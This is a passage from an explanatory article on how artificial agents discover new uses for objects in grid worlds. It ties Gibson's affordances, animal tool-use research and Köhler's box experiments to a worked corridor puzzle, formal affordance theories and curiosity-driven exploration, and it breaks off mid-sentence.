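# Learning new uses for objects in grid worlds: tool use and affordance discovery as tests of general agents

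## Grid worlds, affordances and tool use

Tool-use tasks in grid worlds are small simulated puzzles that an artificial agent (a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions) can solve only by finding a use for an object. In a typical task, a room contains a box, a switch in the floor and a door several steps from the switch. The door stays open only while something rests on the switch. The agent can open it by stepping onto the switch, but the door shuts when the agent steps off. To get out, the agent must push the box onto the switch, leave it there and walk through the door.

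A holding switch works only while something rests on it. With a latching switch, which stays on after one press, there would be no puzzle, because the agent could step on it once and leave.

Psychologists studied problems like these long before anyone gave them to computers, and much of the vocabulary comes from psychology. The grid and the agent come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward.

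### The grid as a decision process

A grid world consists of cells, some floor and some wall, and time passes in steps. Researchers usually model it as a Markov decision process. The *state*, s, is everything that affects what can happen next. In the room above, it consists of the positions of the agent and the box, which also determine whether the door is open. With a latching switch, the state would also include whether anything has pressed the switch yet. At each step the agent takes one *action*, a, and a *transition* rule, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each possible next state s′. Most box puzzles involve no chance. When the agent walks into the box, both move one cell if the cell beyond is free, and neither moves if it is a wall.

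After each step the agent receives a *reward*, a number, say 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for anything else. An *episode* runs from the starting layout until the agent gets out or runs out of steps. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the agent's aim is a policy with the highest expected return, where

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

and the discount γ is a number a little below 1. The discount makes haste pay. With γ at 0.99, getting out on step 20 is worth about 0.83 and getting out on step 60 about 0.55.

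Liao, Todi and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering Affordance*, take their definition of reinforcement learning from cognitive neuroscience, in which organisms learn "through trial and error to predict and acquire reward". The learner has to divide its time between exploiting (repeating what has worked) and exploring (trying something else in case it works better). An agent that has never left the room with the holding switch has nothing to exploit, because every step has earned no reward, including any that happened to nudge the box the right way.

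The designer gives the agent a fixed set of primitive actions, usually a move in each of four directions. The agent can keep the door open while standing somewhere else only by using a box, because no sequence of moves has that effect in a room without one. Liao and colleagues similarly distinguish the small movements an agent can make at each time step from "larger" actions such as pressing, grasping or sitting, which are what people ordinarily mean when they talk about what a thing affords.

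### Affordances, perceived or not

The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance". In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, he defines an environment's affordances as "what it offers the animal, what it provides or furnishes", whether for good or for harm. His main example is the ground, which affords support if it is roughly level, roughly flat, large enough and rigid enough. What counts as "enough" depends on the animal, so a pond's surface supports a water bug but not a horse. Chemero (2024), in *Affordances*, describes the first published experiment on the subject, from 1984, in which William Warren asked people whether they could climb stairs of various heights. They judged correctly, and their answers varied with the length of their legs.

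Affordances in a grid also depend on the agent. An agent that can only push cannot move a box in the corner of a room, because walls occupy the cells it would have to push from, but an agent that can also pull can move it.

Gibson also insisted that an affordance does not change with the observer's needs. The Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka had argued that a postbox attracts people only when they have a letter to post. Gibson replied that this attraction is temporary and separate from the affordance, because the postbox always affords letter-mailing to anyone who writes letters in a place with a postal service. By that reasoning, the box in the puzzle affords holding down the switch before the agent has a reason to leave.

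Researchers disagree about whether an object affords an action before the agent has noticed that it does. Gibson held that an affordance is "always there to be perceived", though observers may miss it or get it wrong. In one famous experiment, for example, crawling infants patted a sheet of strong glass laid over a drop but still would not venture onto it. McGrenere and Ho (2000), in *Affordances*, give the case of a hidden door in a panelled room, which affords passage to anyone who fits through it even though nothing visible reveals it. Gaver (1991) took the same position when writing for designers of technology. Donald Norman, whose 1988 book made the word popular in design, used it for the clues an object gives about its use. McGrenere and Ho point out that, in Norman's usage, a door with no handle and no plate has no affordance of opening until a clue appears that the user has learned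 to read. Norman (1999) later spelled out the contrast, writing that affordances in Gibson's sense "do not have to be visible, known, or desirable".

*The Theory of Affordances (Gibson, 1979, Chapter 8)* (2026), a post on a psychology blog, continues the argument. It accepts that affordances exist independently of the organism but adds that there must be information by which the organism could perceive them. In the comments, the blogger argues that without this information a property, such as a change in friction underfoot, may matter a great deal for action and still not be an affordance. A commenter objects that this settles the question by definition, because affordances and patterns of information are separate things, and only some of the patterns specify some of the affordances.

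Gibson's reading is the practical one for work on artificial agents, because an agent cannot discover an affordance that exists only once it is discovered. Even the blogger's stricter condition may not be much of a problem here. Ecological psychologists, as Chemero explains, treat action as part of perceiving, since moving closer or turning the head produces new information, and a trial push on a box arguably does the same. But an affordance is different from the agent's idea of it. Langley, Sridharan and Meadows make this distinction explicitly in *Represention, Use, and Acquisition of Affordances in Cognitive Systems* and study the agent's idea, meaning what it stores about which objects let which agents succeed at which activities. In these terms, when an agent wanders the room until time runs out, the box affords holding the switch but the agent has no model of that.

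### What counts as using a tool

Tool use is harder to define than it seems. The survey *Robot tool use* observes that if any use of an object towards a goal counts, then a robot is using a tool when it puts food in a refrigerator or stands on the floor. Researchers in animal behaviour faced the same problem decades earlier.

Dani and Ramsey (2025), in *Tool Use Beyond Humans*, find that the classic definitions share one structure, in which a user employs a tool to affect a target. When a climber grips a knob of rock, only two of these three parts are present, so the rock is not a tool. The standard modern definition, by Shumaker and colleagues in 2011, keeps the three parts and adds conditions. The tool must be an external object that the user can manipulate, and it must change the form, position or condition of something else or of the user. The user must also handle the tool during or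 before use and be responsible for orienting it properly. Shumaker and colleagues meant this definition to exclude cases such as a laboratory rat pressing a lever for food.

The exclusion fits the puzzle fairly well. An agent that stands on the switch acts directly on a fixture, as the rat does, but one that puts the box there uses a separate object to act on the switch.

Yet one careful definition would probably still exclude a box pushed onto a switch. St. Amant and Horton (2007), in *Revisiting the Definition of Animal Tool Use*, require either a dynamic mechanical interaction, such as striking, probing or levering, or the mediation of information, as when a gorilla tests the depth of water with a stick. Setting up a static arrangement does not qualify, and they argue that earlier definitions wrongly included stacking boxes to reach fruit. They object that stacking and climbing are separate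 behaviours, neither of which is tool use alone, and that the target is unclear, since the boxes alter neither the fruit nor, in any ordinary sense, the ape. Only the first objection applies to the box on a switch, where the target is plainly the switch. Pushing the box prepares for the separate act of walking through the door, much as a carpenter clamps the work before sanding it.

*Impacted Bones*, a review of primate tool use, warns that the choice of definition can change what we conclude about an animal's mind. A broad definition is the most useful for grid worlds: tool use is using one object to change another object, or the agent's own options, in pursuit of a goal. This is close to the proposal in Nautilus' *Tools of the Wild* that tools are "enabling objects", things that make new actions possible. The definition also doesn't imply that the tool user is clever.

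### Köhler's boxes and Duncker's candle

The box-and-switch puzzle descends from tests that Wolfgang Köhler, one of the founders of Gestalt psychology, ran on chimpanzees at a research station on Tenerife in the 1910s. His book *The Mentality of Apes* describes them almost minute by minute. A banana hangs out of reach from a wall or roof, a box stands a few metres away, and the chimpanzee has to drag the box under the banana and climb it.

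Koko, a very young chimpanzee, once moved a box under fruit to reach it, but then failed to repeat the solution. In a later test, the experimenters put the box so close that a slight push would have been enough, but Koko stood on it and stretched without moving it. Five days after that, he attacked the box in a rage and kept glancing back at it between attempts to reach the fruit. Nineteen days after his first success, he stared at the box, seized it, dragged it under the fruit and climbed up, and he kept the solution from then on. In one of the next trials, he put the box down too far away, got off at once and moved it. That correction is better evidence of understanding than the success itself, because an animal repeating a lucky sequence of movements would have no reason to make it.

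Using a second box was harder. When the fruit was hung higher, Sultan pulled one box into place, saw that it was too low and fetched another. He held the second box beside the first, then waved it in the air diagonally above, and finally dragged it round the room, beating it against the wall. He evidently understood that the second box was relevant but had no idea how to combine the two. Köhler's chimpanzees did eventually stack boxes, and Grande stacked as many as four.

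Once the animals had learned to use a box as a footstool, they used ladders, tables, stones, tins and coils of wire the same way. Sultan even pulled the keeper by the hand beneath the fruit and used him as a footstool. But when the only suitable box stood round the corner of a corridor, Sultan did not think of it at first, even after Köhler had walked him past it. He was wrenching a bolt off the door when he abruptly stopped, ran down the corridor and came back with the box. Köhler concluded that a tool easily loses its value for the animal when it is out of sight of the goal.

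These sudden turns are the basis for the claim that chimpanzees show "insight", a quality previously reserved for humans, as Nautilus' *What Became of the Chimps Who Revolutionized Our Understanding of Animal Behavior* relates. The animals' earlier experience weakens this claim. Sultan and another chimpanzee, Rana, both solved a test in which they had to swing a door out and climb it to reach the fruit, but both had often perched on those doors, and Köhler admits that this greatly helped. He could not say exactly what they had learned beforehand.

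Karl Duncker, who had studied with Köhler and his colleagues in Berlin, published the best-known human counterpart in 1935. Participants get a candle, a book of matches and a box of thumbtacks, and have to fix the candle to the wall and light it without dripping wax onto the table. The neat solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. People do better when they receive the box empty than when they receive it full of tacks, although the objects are the same. Duncker called the obstacle functional fixedness, meaning that seeing an object used in its usual way makes it harder to see another use for it.

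On a similar task, in which a box has to serve as a support, six- and seven-year-olds are slower if they have first seen the box used as a container. Five-year-olds show no such effect and outperform the older children in that condition, so the handicap comes with knowledge. In adults working on mechanical puzzles, misleading knowledge of an object's function causes impasses on simple puzzles but seems to play no role on harder ones. An agent that ignores the box in the switch room might therefore be showing functional fixedness if it has spent a million episodes treating boxes as obstacles, but not if it is untrained.

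### Why AI took up the problem, and why in grids

Finding new uses for objects interests AI researchers because a program can do very well at a fixed task by storing what worked, but it can't have stored a use that is new to it. François Chollet later based his definition of intelligence on how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Biologists had reasoned similarly, treating tool use as a proxy for causal understanding and problem solving.

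That proxy has not worked well in animals. Dani and Ramsey cite an experiment by Teschke and colleagues on woodpecker finches, only some of which use tools. The tool users did no better on tests of physical understanding than non-users of their own species or a related finch that never uses tools, and they did better on only one general learning task. Some tool use is evidently a narrow habit. We can infer generality from tool use only when the use is new to the individual, which is difficult to guarantee with a living animal, as Köhler's doors show.

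A simulation helps because the experimenter can build an agent with no prior experience and log every step of its training. *Reasoning and Generalization in RL* (2019) argues that earlier work on tool use lacked a proper framework for measuring generalization. It introduces a benchmark with a discrete environment, modelled on the trap-tube task, a classic animal experiment.

Grids have three practical merits for this. The rules are exact, so there is no arguing afterwards about whether the box was really on the switch. Runs are cheap: Koko needed nineteen days, and a program can play thousands of episodes over a coffee break. And in a small grid the best solution is computable. A room with 30 floor cells, one agent and one box has at most 30 × 29 = 870 states. A search can work outward from the starting layout, listing every state reachable in one action, then in two, and so on, and the first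 time it meets the exit it has the length of the shortest solution. To take rewards into account, the program instead solves

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γV(s′) ]

for every state, where V(s) is the best return obtainable from s and s′ is the state that action a leads to. The best policy is then to take the maximizing action everywhere.

The same search can also test whether the puzzle requires the box. If the search finds no path to the exit once the box is removed, an agent that gets out must have used it. Köhler had no equivalent check, and some of his animals reached the fruit by routes he had not planned for. The check needs more computation as the number of states grows. Ten identical boxes in the same 30 cells give about 600 million states, so designers who want exact answers keep their rooms small.

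Grid worlds also remove the need for physical skill in handling objects. Koko set the box down in the wrong place, Sultan could not get a ladder to stand up, and in the experiments with mechanical puzzles, people with better motor skills were less prone to functional fixedness. In a grid, a push either moves the box one cell or does not. This makes it much easier to tell whether an agent has discovered a use for an object, but it does not show whether the agent could use a real box the same way.

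## How an object adds an action

A six-cell corridor can show what a box can contribute to a task and is small enough to work out by hand.

### The corridor

The cells run from c1 on the left to c6 on the right. The agent starts at c1, a box stands at c3, and a holding switch is set in the floor at c5. A doorway is above c2, with the goal beyond it. The agent can move left, right, up or down, and can push the box but not pull it. A move into a wall, a closed door or a stuck box does nothing.

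```
          goal
          door
  c1       c2       c3       c4       c5       c6
agent               box             switch
```

Without a box, the agent can stand in any of the six corridor cells, so there are six reachable states. The door is open only when the agent is at c5, and the first step back towards the door shuts it. An exhaustive search ends after these six states without reaching the goal, so the task has no solution.

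With the box in place, a state is a pair of positions, one for the agent and one for the box. The box fills the width of the corridor, so the agent always stays to its left.

| Box at | Agent can be at | States |
|---|---|---|
| c3 | c1, c2 | 2 |
| c4 | c1 to c3 | 3 |
| c5 (on the switch) | c1 to c4, doorway, goal | 6 |
| c6 | c1 to c5 | 5 |

That makes 16 states, one of which is the goal. The shortest solution takes seven moves. The agent goes right three times, which pushes the box from c3 to c5 and leaves the agent at c4. It then goes left twice, to c2, and up twice. No shorter solution exists, because pushing the box onto the switch always leaves the agent at c4, and the goal is four moves from there.

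A fourth move to the right makes the level unsolvable. It pushes the box to c6, against the end wall, and the agent would have to stand beyond the wall to push it back. The door stays open at first because the agent, now on c5, is holding the switch down itself. It closes when the agent steps off, so an agent that judged its moves by watching the door would not notice the mistake until then.

The agent has the same four primitive actions with or without the box. The box adds states, including some in which the door is open while the agent is somewhere else. "Holding the door open" is therefore an action only in the broader sense of a short sequence of moves with a result worth naming. The agent has to assemble that sequence from the primitive actions because the environment does not provide it as a single action.

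### How far random movement gets

Suppose the agent picks one of the four directions at random at every step and has unlimited time. It is certain to put the box on the switch eventually. At c1 only one direction in four has any effect, so getting to c2 takes four steps on average. Getting from c2 to c3 takes eight, because the agent sometimes goes back, and getting from c3 to c4 takes twelve. The box is therefore on the switch after 24 steps on average.

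From then on, the agent either reaches the goal or makes the fatal push. Let h be its chance of success from a given position, so that h is 1 at the goal and 0 after the fatal push. At each position in between, the agent is equally likely to move to each neighbouring position, and moves into walls only cause delay. So h at any position is the average of h at its neighbours. (The cell c1 is a side branch that always leads back to c2, so it makes no difference.) Values that are each the average of their two neighbours lie on a straight line, and five moves separate the fatal position from the goal:

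fatal push 0, c4 1/5, c3 2/5, c2 3/5, doorway 4/5, goal 1

The agent is at c4 when the box reaches the switch, so it succeeds with probability 1/5.

For a corridor of another length, let d be the distance from the door's column to the cell beside the box when the box is on the switch. Failure is then one move away and the goal is d + 2 moves away, so the probability of success is

1/(d + 3)

Here d is 2. With d = 17 the agent succeeds one time in 20.

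At these odds, a learning agent that starts by moving at random will reach the reward within a few long episodes, and after that it only has to repeat what worked. Escaping the corridor at the end of training is therefore weak evidence that an agent has understood anything about boxes. The time limit affects the odds far more than the length of the corridor does. If episodes last just seven steps, a random agent has to find the one shortest solution, which happens on average once in 4⁷ = 16,384 attempts.

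### Three changes to the rules

Suppose the switch latches, so it stays on once pressed. The agent no longer needs a box, because in an empty corridor it can walk to c5, walk back to c2 and leave in nine moves. If the box is there, the shortest route still involves pushing it onto the switch and takes seven moves, and an extra push does no harm. An agent might well use the box in a level that doesn't require it, so only a search with the box removed can show whether the level requires it.

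Another agent can also hold a doorway open. In PressurePlate, a grid world for teams, a row of rooms leads to a treasure chest, and each room has a plate and a closed doorway. *Multi-Agent Learning Environments*, an overview of test environments, explains that each agent has a plate that only it can activate, and that it must stay on the plate to keep the doorway open for the others. One agent therefore stays behind in each room. The agents can move in four directions or do nothing. Kim, Choi and Han (2022) used a version in *Strangeness-driven Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* in which each agent sees only the 5 × 5 cells around it.

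The switch in PressurePlate is a holding switch like the one in the corridor, but a box could not replace the teammate, because each plate responds to one particular agent. The difficulty for the team is learning which agent has to wait on which plate.

Even that can be hard. In *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) trained 11 algorithms on this task for 20 million steps each. With four agents, MASER had the best average score, −88. With six agents, MAPPO had the best score, −494, while MASER fell to −5,257 and varied widely between runs.

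Papadopoulos and colleagues call the reward sparse, as do Kim and colleagues, but the overview describes a dense reward based on each agent's distance from its own plate. The large negative scores fit the overview better, since a reward given only for success would not produce them. If the overview is right, the reward guides each agent to its plate, and the agents have little left to discover about what plates are for.

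In Sokoban, a Japanese puzzle game from the early 1980s, a warehouse keeper pushes boxes around a walled grid, one at a time and without pulling, and wins when every box is on a marked square. This winning condition specifies where the boxes belong, so the player doesn't have to discover what they are for. Levels can still be very hard, and, as in the corridor, a careless push can make one unsolvable. If the corridor were a Sokoban level with c5 as the marked square, it would take three moves, and a random agent would always solve it, after 24 steps on average. The same pushes begin the solution to the original task, but there the agent gets no reward until it has also left by the door.

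Box Pushing, another team task in Papadopoulos and colleagues' benchmark, is like Sokoban in this respect. Two agents move two small boxes and a large one to a target area. The large box earns the most reward but moves only if both agents push it at once. PushWorld, a set of pushing puzzles, is closer to the original corridor because some of its objects matter only for what they can do to other objects.

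In the mazes of *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026), the agent is told its goal and its six available actions, but deliberately not what any object is for. The paper calls finding this out affordance discovery in Gibson's sense, as opposed to following instructions. By that standard, Sokoban tests planning with a known affordance.

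### Affordances as pairs of states and actions

Informally, holding the door open is an affordance of the box in the corridor. In *What can I do here?*, Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) define affordances precisely enough to check, using the Markov decision process.

They begin with what they call an *intent*. For an action a, the intent Iₐ assigns to each state s a probability distribution over the next states that a is supposed to bring about. The environment has its own distribution, P(·|s, a), for what actually happens. The intent is satisfied to degree ε in state s if

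d(Iₐ(s), P(·|s, a)) ≤ ε

where d is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. Suppose the floor is slippery, so that a move intended to take the agent one cell left works 90% of the time and otherwise leaves it where it was. Then d is 0.1, and the move counts as afforded if we tolerate an ε of 0.1 or more.

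The *affordance* for a set of intents is then a set of state-action pairs (s, a) in which a satisfies its intent in s. In an empty room, if the intent is to move left, the affordance pairs the action "left" with every cell except those along the left-hand wall.

Intents are defined without reference to reward. Khetarpal and colleagues give the example of a coffee machine, which affords making coffee even to an agent with an upset stomach. This agrees with Gibson's reply to Koffka about the postbox. Khetarpal and colleagues also compare intents to empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence its future.

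In the corridor, the agent has four actions in each of the 15 states other than the goal, which makes 60 state-action pairs. Each action is intended to move the agent one cell in the named direction, along with the box if it is in the way. This happens in 26 of the pairs, which are the afforded ones. In the other 34, the agent is blocked by a wall, a closed door or the stuck box. The planner can safely ignore those 34, since bumping into things never helps here, and doing so cuts the number of possible policies from 4¹⁵, about 1.07 billion, to 1,536.

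A slightly different intent, natural for a navigation task, is that the agent moves one cell and everything else stays where it is. The three pushes do not satisfy it, which leaves 23 pairs. An agent that plans with these pairs alone can only walk between c1 and c2, so it correctly concludes that they offer no way out.

We can also use an intent to pick out the crucial step. Suppose the action "right" has the intent of ending with the box on the switch and the agent beside it at c4. The action can satisfy this intent from two states. In one, the agent is at c3 and pushes the box from c4 onto the switch. In the other, the box is already on the switch and the agent walks up to it. The definition doesn't distinguish these cases because it depends on the outcome that follows an action, not on whether the action moved the box. To separate them, the intent has to include the box's previous position.

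### The price of planning with intents

An agent that believes its intents can plan as if every action did exactly what it was supposed to do. Khetarpal and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can cost. If Rmax is the largest possible reward for a step, the loss in value compared with the best policy is at most

2εγRmax / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest mismatch between an intent and reality. The proof adds up the errors one step at a time. A mismatch of ε can distort the estimated value of a single step by at most εγRmax/(1 − γ), because no future return is larger than Rmax/(1 − γ). These distortions build up over the agent's planning horizon, which contributes another factor of 1/(1 − γ). The 2 appears because the agent can undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one it picks.

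The sum of differences is halved in the definition of d but not in the theorem's ε. The bound holds either way under the paper's assumption that rewards are never negative.

The guarantee is loose when the agent looks far ahead. With γ = 0.99 and Rmax = 1, the loss could be as much as 19,800ε. No policy can earn more than 100 under those settings, so the bound is useful only if ε is below about 0.005. With γ = 0.9, the threshold is about 0.06.

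The corridor also shows why it matters that the theorem defines ε as the largest mismatch over all pairs of state and action, including those the agent discards. If ε covered only the afforded pairs, which are the only ones the agent plans with, the bound would fail for the agent whose intents leave the box in place. Its 23 remaining intents are perfectly accurate, so ε would be 0 and the bound on the loss would be 0. But the best policy is worth 0.99⁶, or about 0.94, from the start, and this agent earns nothing. For the bound to hold with only the afforded pairs, the best actions have to be among those the agent keeps, and an agent that has not yet found the use of the box cannot check this.

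A second theorem covers agents that learn their model of the environment from data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

(2Rmax / (1 − γ)²) × (2γε + √((1/2n) log(2|AF||Π|/δ)))

Here n is the amount of data, |AF| is the number of afforded pairs, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be best given those pairs. The first term in the bracket is the loss from inaccurate intents. The second is the risk that a bad policy looks good by luck, and it falls as the agent collects more data or considers fewer policies. In the corridor, going from 60 pairs to 26 roughly halves the logarithm if δ is 0.05, so the agent needs about half as much data for the same protection against luck.

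### Experiments in grids without objects

Khetarpal and colleagues tested these ideas in several small worlds. In one experiment, they measured planning time in a single room and in a maze of obstacles called Pachinko, with grids from 7 to 25 cells across. Actions failed half the time. Planning was significantly faster when it used only afforded actions, especially in grids wider than 15 cells.

In another experiment, on a 19 × 19 Pachinko grid, the agent had to learn the effects of its actions from random trajectories of ten steps each. The chance that an action worked varied from place to place, between 10% and 100%. The affordance kept only actions whose chance of success met a threshold, so raising the threshold made it more selective. With only 25 to 200 trajectories, an intermediate threshold gave the best plans. A lower one kept so many actions that the agent estimated their effects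 badly, and a higher one ruled out useful actions. With more data, keeping more actions gave better plans, as the second theorem predicts.

When they gave the agent exact knowledge and made its actions reliable, the intents matched reality and there was no loss at any setting.

Agents also learned affordances. A small neural network, trained on random movement in a square world with a wall across it, learned to predict which of four intents (moving left, right, up or down) each action would complete at each position. It learned that an agent next to the wall cannot move through it.

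A second network then learned to predict the results of actions, using only those that the first network classified as possible. The researchers tested generalisation with a displacement of 0.75, when the training data had none above 0.5. For moves away from the wall, all five networks trained this way made reasonable predictions, compared with one of five trained on all actions. For moves into the wall, the networks trained on all actions predicted that the agent could pass through. In the two-network system, the first network classified the move as impossible, so the second made no prediction.

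This is decent evidence that knowing what is possible makes it easier to learn what will happen. It is not evidence about tools, because these worlds contain nothing to push and the agents learned only where the walls are. The learning method also depends on a function, supplied by the researchers, that checks whether each step completed each intent. In the corridor, the same network could learn which push puts the box on the switch, but only if someone had already specified "box on the switch" as an outcome to check for, and identifying that outcome is most of the discovery. Khetarpal and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the intents in advance is a limitation and suggest that agents could learn them from data.

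Their definition also covers only single primitive actions. "Right" is afforded at c3, but using the box takes seven moves, so no single state-action pair represents it.

### Affordances as predictions

In *Affordance as general value function*, Graves, Günther and Luo (2020) consider longer courses of action. They represent an action possibility as an option, which has a rule for when it can start, a policy to follow and a rule for when it stops. They define an affordance as an option paired with a prediction of how well it will turn out.

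The prediction is a *general value function*. An ordinary value function predicts how much reward an agent will collect. A general value function predicts the discounted total of any number that the agent can measure, called the *cumulant*:

V(s) = E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …]

where c₁, c₂ and so on are the values of the cumulant on successive steps and the sum ends when the option does. For a car, the cumulant might be a measure of safety or of the passengers' comfort. One agent can learn many such predictions at once, about many options, from the same stream of experience.

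One option in the corridor is "go right until the box is on the switch". With a cumulant that is 1 when the box arrives there and 0 otherwise, and γ = 0.99, the prediction from the start is 0.99², or about 0.98, because the box arrives on the third step. Another option, "go right until nothing moves", begins with the same three moves but then pushes the box off the switch, which the agent can't undo. If the cumulant is 1 only when the option ends with the box on the switch, the prediction from the start is 0. The box and the switch are the same in both cases, so the predictions differ only because of what the agent intends to do with them.

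This is much closer to what people mean when they say that a box can hold a door open than a set of one-step pairs is. Like Gibson's original definition, it also allows affordances to vary in degree and to be harmful as well as beneficial, whereas Khetarpal and colleagues' affordances are either present or absent once ε is fixed.

Graves and colleagues also describe how one option can make another available, as happens with the box. Suppose a second option is "walk to c2 and go up twice", with a cumulant of 1 for reaching the goal. Its prediction is about 0.97 from c4 when the box is on the switch and 0 from any state where the box is off the switch. Graves and colleagues suggest letting an option start only where its predicted success is above some threshold. Under that rule, the second option is unavailable at the start of the level, and the first option makes it available. Researchers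 often assume instead that an option can start anywhere, and an agent built on that assumption would have no record of what the box had changed.

One of their main arguments for using general value functions is speed. A general value function predicts the long-run result in a single calculation, while an agent that predicts one step at a time takes longer the further ahead it looks, and its errors compound. They connect this with Gibson's claim that animals perceive affordances directly, without working them out.

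The step-by-step method has an advantage, though, when the agent has to find a new use for an object. An agent that knows what pushing does and what the switch does could combine the two and foresee the solution before it had ever put a box on a switch. Predictions about an option have to be learned from experience, and the agent has little to learn them from until its experience includes a box on a switch. The speed of these predictions is therefore most useful after the agent has discovered the new use.

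Graves and colleagues support the proposal mainly by reinterpreting existing work. One example is a robot that picks objects out of bins by predicting whether each of thousands of possible grasps will succeed. They argue that these predictions are effectively general value functions, with success or failure as the cumulant. The argument is persuasive, but it shows only that the framework can describe affordances that engineers had already chosen. They call the automatic discovery of new affordances perhaps the "holy grail of robotics", and say that research on discovering options is at a very early stage and that the discovery of cumulants has received little attention.

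### The list of actions

Khetarpal and colleagues' definition needs intents supplied from outside, and Graves and colleagues' needs options and cumulants. Both also take the agent's primitive actions as given. That is reasonable in a grid world, where the designer fixes the controls, but it means that the first theory can only remove actions that won't work from an existing list. The box in the corridor requires adding an action to the list. The second theory can represent the new action as an option, but it doesn't explain how the agent acquires that option.

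*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to many tasks and to longer, ready-made actions such as picking up a block. It considers a task that only one sequence of L actions can solve. Guessing among n actions at each step takes nᴸ attempts on average, or kᴸ if the agent has narrowed the choice to k. For an agent that has to leave the corridor in exactly seven moves, ruling out "down" reduces the expected number of attempts from 4⁷ (16,384) to 3⁷ (2,187). If the agent's list of actions leaves out "up", the expected number is infinite, because the solution requires that move.

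To guard against this, they let the agent occasionally try something from outside its shortlist. They prove that an agent can adjust how often it does so as it goes along, and that this takes at most e(2L + 3) times as many attempts as the best fixed setting. For seven steps (L = 7), that is about 46 times as many, which is still better than waiting forever.

They also tested a shortlist written by a language model. In a simulation where a robot arm had to gather coloured blocks, the model listed the possible actions and then predicted the results of only those. With three blocks, the search found a rewarding arrangement after an average of 2.75 simulated attempts, while a search without the shortlist found none within its limit of four. The resulting plans took five steps, compared with two when the researchers supplied a perfect shortlist. These are averages over only four runs.

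The language model's instructions also included rules, such as that a block can move only if nothing is on top of it, and the robot came with a working routine for each action. Even the safeguard against a bad shortlist relies on a longer list that someone has written in advance. In the corridor, that longer list could be just the four moves, which are enough to build the solution, but the agent would then have to rebuild it from single steps every time. Agents could instead create extended actions of their own, which the 2020 paper mentions as possible future work. The list would then keep growing, and affordances would help agents decide which actions are worth considering in a given state.

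## How an agent finds out what an object can do

An agent that is rewarded only for reaching the goal has nothing to learn from at first. Suppose it keeps an estimate V(s) of the return from each state, with every estimate starting at 0, and after each move shifts V(s) towards

r + γV(s′)

where r is the reward for the move and s′ is the new state. Before the first success both terms are 0, so the estimate stays where it was, whatever the agent does with the box.

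The first time the agent steps from the doorway to the goal, only the value of the doorway rises. On the next success, the agent raises the value of standing at c2 with the box on the switch, because that state leads to the doorway. The start is seven moves from the goal, so its value becomes positive only on the seventh success. Better methods credit the whole route at once, but they also need one complete success.

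The designer could pay the agent for putting the box on the switch, but that would give away the discovery. The usual alternative is intrinsic motivation, a reward that the agent computes for itself from its own experience. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the total reward as

r = rᵉ + βrⁱ

where rᵉ comes from the task, rⁱ comes from the agent and β sets the balance between them. The overview *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) observes that researchers use intrinsic motivation mostly for exploration, especially when task rewards are sparse, delayed or misleading. The agent is supposed to stumble on the use of the box while it pursues something else, and the methods differ in what that something else is.

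### Novelty

A count-based bonus pays the agent for reaching states it has rarely visited. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) used this version in Atari video games:

bonus = 0.05 / √(N(s) + 0.01)

A state is worth 0.5 when the agent has never visited it, about 0.05 after one visit and 0.005 after 100 visits.

This works well in the corridor. The bonus for walking between c1 and c2 soon shrinks, and the only way to reach anything new is to push the box. Pushing the box too far earns just as high a bonus, since the five states with the box stuck at c6 are as new as those with the door open. But the visit counts carry over between episodes, so once the agent has visited the dead-end states enough times, the doorway and the goal are the newest places left.

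Counting stops working when states seldom repeat, as in a room with ten boxes or on a video screen. The 2016 paper therefore replaced N(s) with a pseudo-count, which a statistical model estimates from how familiar the screen looks. The gains were largest in Venture and Montezuma's Revenge, which is perhaps the hardest game in the Atari collection.

Count-based bonuses, though an older idea, did well in later comparisons. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), pseudo-counts reached 5,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge within 200 million frames, matching newer bonuses, while mostly random exploration did poorly. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also found little difference between methods in the standard game. In a version where actions had less reliable effects, however, the paper's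 count-based bonus beat a bonus based on prediction error.

### Surprise and the noisy television

Curiosity, in the technical sense, pays the agent for being wrong. The agent trains a world model θ to predict the next state and receives the size of the error as its reward:

rⁱ = ‖θ(s, a) − s′‖

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) traces this formula to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work. Suppose the state is a pair of numbers, the agent's cell and the box's cell, and the model has only seen the agent walk. When the agent moves from c2 to c3, where the box is, the model predicts that the box will stay put, giving (3, 3). The push actually moves the box to c4, giving (3, 4). The prediction is off by 1, so the first push earns a reward of 1. Further walking between c1 and c2 earns almost nothing because the model already predicts it well.

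Unlike a table of counts, a model can generalise. After a few pushes it may predict all pushes correctly, wherever the box is. The agent then doesn't have to try every box position, but it also gets no reward for pushing the box the last cell onto the switch. It has to make that push before it reaches the next surprise, which is the door opening.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), agents whose only reward was curiosity learned to play many Atari games. Two curious agents playing Pong against each other learned to keep up rallies, although prolonging a rally doesn't score points.

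The standard objection to curiosity is that it rewards irrelevant novelty. A television showing random static is never predictable, so a curious agent can earn reward forever by watching it. The 2018 study tested this thought experiment by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. It confirmed that this kind of randomness can be a problem for curious agents.

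One reply is to count only surprises about things the agent can control. A network learns to predict the agent's action from the observations before and after it. The agent then measures its prediction errors only in the features this network uses, which should leave out TV static that the agent can't affect. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts that this method fails if the agent has a remote control for the TV, because the picture then depends on its actions.

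Another reply is to reward learning progress, meaning the improvement in the model:

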